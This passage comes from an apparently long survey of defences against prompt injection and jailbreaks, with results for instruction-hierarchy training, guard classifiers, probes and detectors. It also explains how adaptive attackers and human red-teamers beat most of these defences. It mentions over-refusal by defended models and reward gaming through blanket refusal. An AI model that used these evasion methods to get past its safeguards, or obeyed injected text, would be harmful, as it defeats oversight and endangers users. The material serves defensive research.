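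Meta-SecAlign, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested the method on larger models and agents. The table gives results in per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and two commercial models. AgentDojo has 97 tasks that need tools, WASP has 37 web-browsing tasks, and SEP hides harmless unrelated instructions in data.

| | No training defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
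| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 92.8 |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| SEP attack success | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 | 52.6 | 74.6 |

SecAlign's perfect security score on AgentDojo is very weak evidence that it resists prompt injection, because the model completed only six of the 97 tasks. An agent that does so little is unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions, even if it has no defense against them.

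Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues traced much of the problem to a shortcut that models could learn from SecAlign's training. The training always put the injection at the end of the data, so a model could learn to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's request. One model trained this way returned an empty reply when asked to read a file of landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment.

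Meta-SecAlign places about half of the injections at the beginning of the data instead of the end. It also takes both replies in each pair from the model itself, before the defensive training, rather than from SecAlign's older annotator, so that the model doesn't have to learn another model's style at the same time. Both changes were necessary, because with either one alone the model completed only 15.5 per cent of AgentDojo tasks.

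The rise from 59.8 to 84.5 per cent occurred because the training happened to stop this model from looping or failing to call tools. The researchers could not determine why the training had this effect. Three other models lost about one or two points, so the rise is not a general benefit of the defence. The small loss on WASP is one task out of 37.

The method also made the model better at working with text that contains commands. When asked to rephrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9 per cent of the time, up from 19.8 per cent before training. But the method depends on the software correctly labelling each piece of text as trusted or untrusted. It also does not address malicious users, and strong adaptive attacks still beat it.

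### The instruction hierarchy

Most products need more than two categories, because a user may change the language of a summary but not the developer's safety rules. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's answer, which ranks the system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool output. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise ignore or refuse it.

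Training on this needs examples of instructions that fit together and instructions that conflict. For those that fit, the researchers split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels. The target was the reply to the whole request. For conflicts, the target was the reply the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. To create conflicts for web browsing, they trained an attacker model to insert instructions into search results and kept the original answer as the target.

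Researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by a hierarchy and compared it with a version trained only on general abilities. Resistance to attacks that extract the system prompt improved by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30 per cent, even though the training included none. Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training on it. The model trained on the hierarchy kept its general abilities but more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

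The 2024 version treated every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as a conflict, so a user could not authorize the model to follow instructions in an email. OpenAI has since added a separate level for developers between the system and the user, as in the harmony format.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, states the newer rule in terms of sets. The rule starts with every possible reply, then goes through the roles from highest rank to lowest and keeps only the replies that satisfy each role's instructions. If a role's instructions would leave no replies, they are void. For example, if the email assistant's developer allows at most three sentences and the user wants French, the remaining replies are in French and at most three sentences long. An instruction in an email to write ten sentences would leave no replies, so the model ignores it.

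This rule settles direct contradictions, but many injections don't contradict anything. The assistant can follow an injected instruction to mention a new bank account and still write three sentences of French. Taken literally, the rule would allow this unless a higher-ranking instruction excluded it. A product therefore also needs a policy such as the Model Spec's, which gives tool output no authority unless someone delegates it.

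To turn conflicts between instructions into training data, Guo and colleagues had a language model write tasks with three parts: a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a lower-ranking message and a short program that checks the reply. For example, the instruction might require JSON, a structured data format whose validity a program can check reliably. An attacker model fills the blank, tests its message on the current version of the model being trained and uses the result of the check to revise the message, within a fixed budget. The model then trains on the completed task and gets a reward when its reply passes the check, so the attacks have to get harder as the model improves.

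A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing everything, so some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the system message gives a password and states that it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it.

Averaged over 16 tests, the share of conflicts that GPT-5 Mini handled correctly rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. The model also reached the maximum score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents, though that test used a fixed set of attacks. Its science and mathematics scores held steady, but its win rate in ordinary conversation against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 46 to 40. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, but they might matter to a company that sells a chatbot. The method also rests on the assumption that training on conflicts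 simple enough for a program to check will prepare a model for conflicts that require judgement.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations of the higher levels more heavily. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's largest effort of this kind, which used an attacker model trained through self-play to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust to prompt injections". However, the new handwritten attack in *LongPIBench* beat GPT-5.6 more than half the time.

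### Reasoning about each instruction

The methods described so far train a model to react correctly to an instruction's source. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to examine the instructions before answering. The model lists every instruction in its input, decides whether each one violates the system prompt, and then decides which to follow. For the landlord's email, it would list the user's question and the hidden note about a new account, reject the note and write the summary. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning used in training.

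The researchers trained four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. This table gives the average share of attacks that each method resisted, in per cent, when the attacker was trying to divert the model from its task:

| Defence | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Segment embeddings | 60.5 | 72.9 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 51.0 | 85.9 |
| Same training examples, no reasoning | 53.5 | 60.1 |
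| Training with reasoning | 91.5 | 93.4 |

Comparing the last two rows is the most informative, because it shows what the reasoning adds to the same examples. The advantage over Meta-SecAlign is large for direct injection, which Meta-SecAlign was not designed to stop, and 7.5 points for indirect injection. The training and test attacks shared no instructions but fell into the same three threat categories, so the results may be worse for other kinds of attack.

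The method did not reduce the model's general usefulness, but the model has to write out its reasoning before every reply, which makes replies slower and more expensive. The method also assumes that the system prompt is specific enough to judge an instruction against. With a vague prompt, the model has little basis for rejecting a request that sounds like part of its job. Because the reasoning is text, an attacker can also imitate it, and Ye and colleagues found that injections can succeed this way.

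### Separate representations for instructions and data

Telephone networks once had a similar problem because they carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice. People could make free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like language models to have a separate channel for instructions, but see no straightforward way to build one with current designs.

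Some researchers have tried to come closer by changing the vectors that represent tokens. With segment embeddings, the software adds a vector for the source to the vector for each token:

input vector = embedding(token) + embedding(source)

One design adds a vector to the embedding of each token marked as data. If a word's embedding is (3, 1) and the vector for "data" is (0, 2), the word enters the model as (3, 3) in an email but not in a system prompt. Another design rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed angle, which adds no learned parameters at the input. A quarter turn would change (3, 1) to (−1, 3). Both designs label every token rather than only the start of a message, and an attacker can't forge the label by typing it because the software sets it.

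These designs protect the label, but the model still has to learn what it means, so they don't guarantee how the model will behave. In tests by Chang and colleagues, segment embeddings resisted only about 22 per cent of attacks that moved gradually from the surrounding topic to the payload. That figure comes from a rival team. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the methods compared used different training data.

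A direct way to measure separation is to give the model the same instruction twice, once from the user and once inside the data:

separation = P(ignored in data | followed when the user gives it)

If a model follows 80 of 100 instructions from the user, and ignores 60 of those 80 when they appear in data, its separation is 75 per cent. The score counts only instructions the model follows when the user gives them, because a model that can't follow an instruction at all would otherwise look secure. Each of SEP's roughly 9,100 hidden instructions has a word that almost always appears in the reply if the model obeys and almost never otherwise, which makes obedience simple to check.

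Leading commercial models separate instructions from data rather poorly on this kind of test. Meta-SecAlign reports that at least one of six attack wordings worked on 52.6 per cent of SEP samples for GPT-5 and 74.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, yet attacks on the same models in AgentDojo almost always failed. SEP's hidden instructions are harmless, whereas AgentDojo's try to trigger malicious tool calls. The models may therefore have learned to recognise suspicious actions more than to distinguish between sources of text. If so, they would be more vulnerable to an injection that asks for something ordinary, such as omitting a deadline from a summary.

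## Detecting manipulative prompts

A developer who uses a model through an API can't retrain it or change how it represents text, but can check its inputs and outputs. A detector might hold back a suspicious email before the assistant reads it, or stop a harmful reply before the user sees it. The model then doesn't have to resist the attack itself. But the detector has to pick out a few hostile texts from many ordinary ones, and it can fail by missing attacks or by blocking legitimate use.

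### Filters for unnatural text

Strings found by gradient search are usually gibberish, so the simplest filters look for high perplexity, the measure of improbable text mentioned earlier:

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log P(token i | tokens before it), over the n tokens of the text

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, and if the probability is 1/5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. The search for a jailbreak suffix doesn't reward fluency, so most of the tokens it picks are very unlikely to follow the ones before them, which gives the suffix a high perplexity.

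Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on suffixes made with Zou and colleagues' method. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful requests without suffixes. The filter caught nearly every suffix across five small models. A second version checked ten tokens at a time, because averaging over a long fluent request can mask a short stretch of gibberish. But the two versions also flagged 6 and 9 per cent of ordinary instructions, which Jain and colleagues considered too many to reject outright.

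Fluent attacks, including natural-sounding triggers and injections in plain English, have ordinary perplexity, so they pass perplexity filters. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that automated methods could already write jailbreaks natural enough to get past them.

Jain and colleagues also tested two ways of disrupting a suffix without first detecting it. In the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each prompt before it reached the target model. On Vicuna-7B, the suffixes' success rate fell from 79 to 5 per cent, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. However, paraphrasing lowered the quality of ordinary replies by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, perhaps partly because the paraphraser sometimes answered a prompt instead of rewriting it.

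The second method, retokenising, keeps the words but cuts them into smaller tokens, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying". It reduced the suffixes' success rate on Vicuna only to 52 per cent. It also raised the success rate of harmful requests without a suffix from 6 to 11 per cent, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse mainly when text was cut in the usual way.

A good paraphrase preserves a prompt's meaning, so paraphrasing should do little against an attack that works through meaning. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested paraphrasing on 300 harmful requests in ordinary language. The attack success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B fell only from 34.0 to 31.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 21.7 to 13.7 per cent, so paraphrasing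 may still help some models.

### Perturbing the input and comparing the answers

Optimised suffixes are fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10 per cent of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1 per cent. Their defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and runs the model on all of them. It then checks which replies are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. If each altered copy defeats the attack independently with probability α, the chance that a vote among N copies defeats it is

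P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and an α of 0.8, the defence succeeds 94 per cent of the time. With an α of 0.4, it succeeds only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting strengthens whichever result is more common, so it helps against fragile gibberish but could backfire against a plain-English jailbreak that still works with a few typing errors.

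Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix fails exactly when at least k of its characters change, and from this they derive a guarantee of the defence's success rate. But a developer doesn't know k for an unseen attack, so the guarantee can't show that a product is safe. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) adds that changing characters harms the model's ordinary performance too much, and proposes changes that preserve meaning instead.

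Kumar and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee with a procedure called erase-and-check. It removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, runs a safety filter on every version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds a suffix within that limit to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the filter checks it without the suffix. With Llama 2 as the filter and a limit of 20 tokens, the procedure was guaranteed to catch 92 per cent of a set of harmful requests, and it wrongly rejected 3 per cent of safe ones.

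This guarantee holds however the attacker found the suffix, but it covers only added text, so an attacker who rewords the request can still get past the filter. The guarantee also depends on the filter recognising the original request as harmful, so it doesn't help against the many prompt injections that ask for something harmless. Checking for added text elsewhere in the prompt quickly becomes impractical. A suffix of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks, but up to three added tokens scattered anywhere in a 100-token prompt would require 166,751.

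### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs, its outputs or both. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model on labelled examples of hostile and ordinary text. An input guard can stop an attack before the main model reads it. An output guard can stop an attack that went undetected in the input, if the resulting output looks harmful.

Guards can do very badly on text unlike their training examples. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's PromptGuard on a strong type of optimised injection. PromptGuard detected every injection, but it also flagged 60 to 100 per cent of clean texts, depending on the task.

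In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Google's ShieldGemma passed 98 per cent of ordinary prompts but blocked less than 5 per cent of attacks. Their much simpler classifier, based on weighted word counts, blocked 96.5 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocked 13 per cent of ordinary prompts. The comparison favours the simple classifier, because it was trained on examples from the same collection as the test. ShieldGemma also checked prompts against safety guidelines, which an injection may not break.

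If a classifier decides which prompts the other defences protect, the harmful prompts it misses get no protection from them. Bayoumi and colleagues first built a system that applied other defences only to prompts that a classifier had flagged. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts, and these accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks. They then removed the classifier, protected every prompt and had the model reread each of its replies in a fresh context before releasing it. On the fixed set of harmful prompts, the attack success rate fell to 9.7 per cent for Qwen and 4.0 per cent for Llama. But Qwen refused 19.6 per cent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 9.6 per cent, and Llama refused 25.6 per cent, up from 8.0 per cent.

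Researchers have also found universal triggers that work against guard models.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an email assistant handles 100,000 messages, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. In general,

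share of alarms that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the share of inputs that are hostile, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches and *f* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Catching every attack would barely change the result. Lowering *f* to 0.1 per cent would make about half the alarms real.

Rao and colleagues' classifier was 93.4 per cent accurate on a test set in which about two thirds of the prompts were attacks. In the email example, where attacks are much rarer, it would raise nearly 13,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Attacks can be rarer still for an agent that browses the web. If one page in 100,000 contains an injection, as in the scan mentioned earlier, only about one in a thousand alarms from the detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be real.

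The harm from false alarms depends on what the software does with flagged messages. If it deletes them all, the user loses 999 legitimate messages. If it sends them to a slower, more accurate check, most false alarms only use some computing time.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's guards, which have the most published testing. The company starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explanations of household chemicals but forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A model without refusal training writes requests and replies for each category. The company then translates and rewords these examples or adds known jailbreak techniques to them, and also uses a model to write new attacks. It fine-tunes guard models on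 the results. To cover a new danger, it can change the constitution and generate new examples.

The first system had one guard for the user's input and another for the model's reply. As the model wrote, the second guard estimated after each token whether the complete reply would be harmful, and could stop it partway through. Users could therefore still see replies appear word by word.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None contained passing answers to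 all ten questions, though nine contained passing answers to more than six. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by making the question more innocent or by producing answers long enough to pick up points through volume.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. The better-known results come from a later version that used smaller guards and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the guards. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and it raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. But Sharma and colleagues report no human red-teaming of this version, so the paper doesn't show that one system could both withstand skilled attackers and be practical to use. Anthropic later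 said that a bug bounty on the first generation of guards had produced one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to a system that used separate classifiers for requests and replies. Attackers had learned to evade that system by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model reply in code words that meant nothing without the request. These disguises also made the model less capable: one cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and another cut it to 49 per cent. The new system uses an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the request. Because this takes more compute, a lighter first stage decides which conversations need the full check.

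| System | Computing cost (separate guards = 100) | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight.

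Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1 per cent of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security is less certain than the saving in compute, because so few jailbreaks were found. At the rate found for the separate guards, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The target questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

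The final system refuses one request in 2,000, which Anthropic describes as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. The separate guards in the table already refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so most of that drop didn't come from the new design. The final rate is still impressively low. With that false-alarm rate, the detector in the email example would raise 50 false alarms instead of 999. If it still caught 95 per cent of attacks, about two thirds of its alarms would be real.

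This approach works best when the content itself is dangerous. A constitution can forbid instructions for making a weapon, but it can't list every false deadline that an injection might put in an email summary.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The first stage of Anthropic's final system is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. These are the numbers that the model computes at each layer while it processes text. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

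P(harmful | text so far) = σ(W · activations + b)

Here *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ turns the total into a probability. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model.

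Training the probe is harder because each label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe must give a score at every token. A harmful conversation may begin innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly scoring that part as harmless. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token would not raise an alarm. Both changes helped in tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming.

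In production, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined their scores. The combination beat either one alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mixture using the test data, so the measured gain may be slightly too high. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible for attackers who can't see the activations, but the red-teaming didn't include any who could.

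Most developers who rent a model can't see its activations either. Some APIs do return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, which Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DualSentinel*, use to detect both backdoors and prompt injections. When an attack forces a model to write a fixed string, the model is almost certain of each token for an unusually long stretch. Entropy measures its uncertainty:

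entropy = −Σ q log q, over the probabilities q of the likeliest tokens

Pang and colleagues found that while a model was writing an attacker's string, the entropy of its next-token probabilities mostly stayed below 0.01. For comparison, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 99.9 and 0.1 per cent give 0.008. A model may also be very certain when it states a fact, so their software gives the model a different task with the same input and checks whether the low entropy returns. They report nearly perfect detection with almost no false alarms, but only on attacks that dictate the exact words of the output. The method may miss an injection that tells an assistant to leave a deadline out of a summary, because the assistant can write the rest normally.

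### Hidden tests for injected instructions

A developer can also check an email for injections by testing whether it stops a separate model from following a simple instruction. The developer's software tells that model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the email. If the reply doesn't contain the key, the email probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead.

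DataSentinel improves this test by making the test model *easier* to distract. Its training alternates between an attacker that improves its injections and a detector that learns to catch them:

min over detectors { max over injections [ log P(key | injected text) + log P(attacker's output | injected text) ] − log P(key | clean text) }

The test model gives the first and last probabilities, and the application's model gives the middle one. The attacker wants the application to obey the injection while the test model still repeats the key. Training the detector makes the key less likely when the text contains an injection and more likely when the text is clean.

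DataSentinel missed at most 7 per cent of attacks of nine existing kinds, and raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts. Without the special training, the test missed up to 21 per cent of optimised attacks and wrongly flagged up to 10 per cent of clean texts, depending on the task. One false alarm in 700 is very good, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be as high as 0.8 per cent. The clean texts also came from standard language datasets, so the result doesn't show how often the detector would flag an honest email that asks for something, such as a reply by Tuesday.

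The detector largely failed when the attacker's task was the same as the application's. When both were sentiment analysis, it missed 87 per cent of attacks designed to evade it. An attacker who only wants the wrong label doesn't need an instruction, and text without one may not distract the test model. The universal triggers of 2019 worked without instructions, so a good injection detector may offer little protection against them.

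*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injection by testing the agent itself. At each step, the software runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise what the tools have returned and carry out any instructions found there. If both runs produce nearly the same tool call, the call probably came from the retrieved text rather than the user, and the software stops the agent before it acts. The software also stores calls from earlier second runs for comparison, because a model with no user task to finish may reach the attacker's task sooner.

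With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four handwritten attacks from 16.1 to 0.2 per cent. It also roughly doubled the number of model calls and reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 80.4 to 68.0 per cent. Adding prompt sandwiching raised that share to 76.3 per cent, with an attack success rate of 0.3 per cent.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that the alarms were not errors because these requests posed real security risks. The requests were risky, but the users had authorized the agent to follow the outside text, so a developer who offers that feature would have to count the alarms as failures.

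The paper's title calls the defence "provable". This refers to a version that uses many different neutral instructions and averages the results, for which the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

where *n* is the number of instructions, θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the average similarity score for harmless actions. With 100 instructions, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, the limit is about 0.03 per cent. A matching formula covers missed attacks. Both assume that the runs make independent errors and that the average score falls on the correct side of the threshold. Runs of the same model on the same email will probably share many errors, and the second assumption means that the detector must already work on average.

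Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. Of these, 73 per cent achieved their goal through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it would also miss an injection that makes an email assistant give the wrong deadline.

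## Whether a model can be made to resist determined attackers

Researchers often test a defence by running a fixed list of attacks against a model with and without the defence. But a real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and changes the attack to beat it. Security researchers usually assume that attackers are adaptive, following Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

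Testing against a fixed list of attacks makes a defence look better than it is. The attacks on the list worked against some earlier model, usually before anyone had built a defence against them. The designers of a new defence have also often seen the list, or one like it, and adjusted their training examples or filter until those attacks fail. A low success rate therefore shows that the defence stops known attacks, which is useful against a careless spammer, but it is poor evidence that the defence would stop someone willing to spend a day trying to break it.

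### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Seven of them appear in the last two sections: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, PromptGuard, DataSentinel and MELON. The other five were RPO, which searches for a defensive prompt; Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks; and three more detectors, Protect AI, PIGuard and Model Armor.

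Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposed some texts, scored them against the defended system, kept the best and used them to propose more. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** They used the older gradient search only on RPO, because they considered it unreliable on language models.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model without safety training saw the defended system's output and a score, then revised its text over five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusted its weights towards whatever had scored well.
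- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising attacks and a second model graded the results, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, so they did not try to limit the resources the attacks used.

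The clearest case is Meta-SecAlign, whose designers had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The evolutionary search reached 96 per cent. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of the search and a fixed attack template that comes with AgentDojo. The search results cover 80 scenarios, and a scenario counts as a success if any query worked.

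| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Meta-SecAlign, fixed | Meta-SecAlign, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 5 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 1 | 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 4 | 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 6 | 94 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 0 | 64 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 4 | 95 |
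| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 4 | 82 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 0 | 84 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so testing only that template would have suggested that the model needed no protection.

The four remaining defences did no better on other benchmarks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against DataSentinel, the attacker had to redirect the application without being detected. The attacks succeeded in every case, and the application then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one would have.

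The search worked better with a description of the defence, but it often succeeded without one. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time with a description and 76 per cent without. Successful searches were also quick, typically needing 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 against Meta-SecAlign.

Some of the paper's conclusions are a little stronger than its results support. Nasr and colleagues say that spotlighting and sandwiching held the fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1 per cent, but the lowest rates come from models that resisted the template even without these defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting also cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent, a large difference for 80 scenarios, although the team says that neither defence made models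 more robust. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, and the team expects a bigger budget to raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini.

PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but with it in place Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74 per cent without it.

The team tested each of the 12 defences alone, whereas a company would normally use several together. The last column of the table is a partial exception, because it adds a second defence to a model that already has one. Adding PIGuard to Meta-SecAlign lowered the adaptive rate from 96 to 64 per cent, but no pair stopped most attacks. Nasr and colleagues say, without giving figures, that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem either. They left out designs that commit an agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have failed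 in most of the scenarios.

### People compared with automated search

People and the evolutionary search both attacked 29 of the AgentDojo scenarios. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. But up to about 500 people tried each scenario and the search ran only once, so this does not mean that a typical person beats the search. Only three people attempted all 29. One of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

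Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 with MELON, for example, between 1 and 2.4 per cent succeeded, depending on how long the model reasoned. These rates are a poor way to compare defences, because attackers' skill and effort differed between challenges. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with spotlighting (43.7 per cent) than without (28.8 per cent).

A few of the published rates are 0.0 per cent, although the paper also says that people beat every challenge. Rounding or a difference in scoring could explain this. A competition entry counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, but the main results dropped that condition.

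### Replies and retests

Chen and colleagues, who designed Meta-SecAlign, accept the result and write in the revised version of their paper that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Their own gradient attack succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time on the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 98.1 per cent on the undefended model. They see their method as one layer that developers can combine with detectors and limits on what an agent may do.

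Nasr and colleagues had pointed to image recognition for a possible solution. Models there became robust when trained on attacks that were optimised against them as they learned, though only to the kinds of attack used in training. Training on a fixed set of attacks had failed. *SecPO* (2026) applies this method to prompt injection. At each step, an attacker model proposes several injections for each example, the software tries them on the current version of the target model, a judge scores the results, and the target model trains on the strongest injection. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

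*SecOPD* (2026), a related method, trains the model on its own replies and corrects them in finer detail than Meta-SecAlign's training does. On the open model Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0 per cent against SecOPD. On AgentDojo's attacks the rates were 5.5 and 4.7 per cent, so testing on that benchmark alone would have missed most of the improvement. However, PISmith existed before SecOPD, and an attack designed specifically against SecOPD might do better.

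Other retests in 2026 mostly agree with Nasr and colleagues. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign all looked strong against fixed attacks on a 4-billion-parameter model, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0 per cent of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended set-ups against an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such code can search a reply for a known password, but it cannot detect a false deadline this way.

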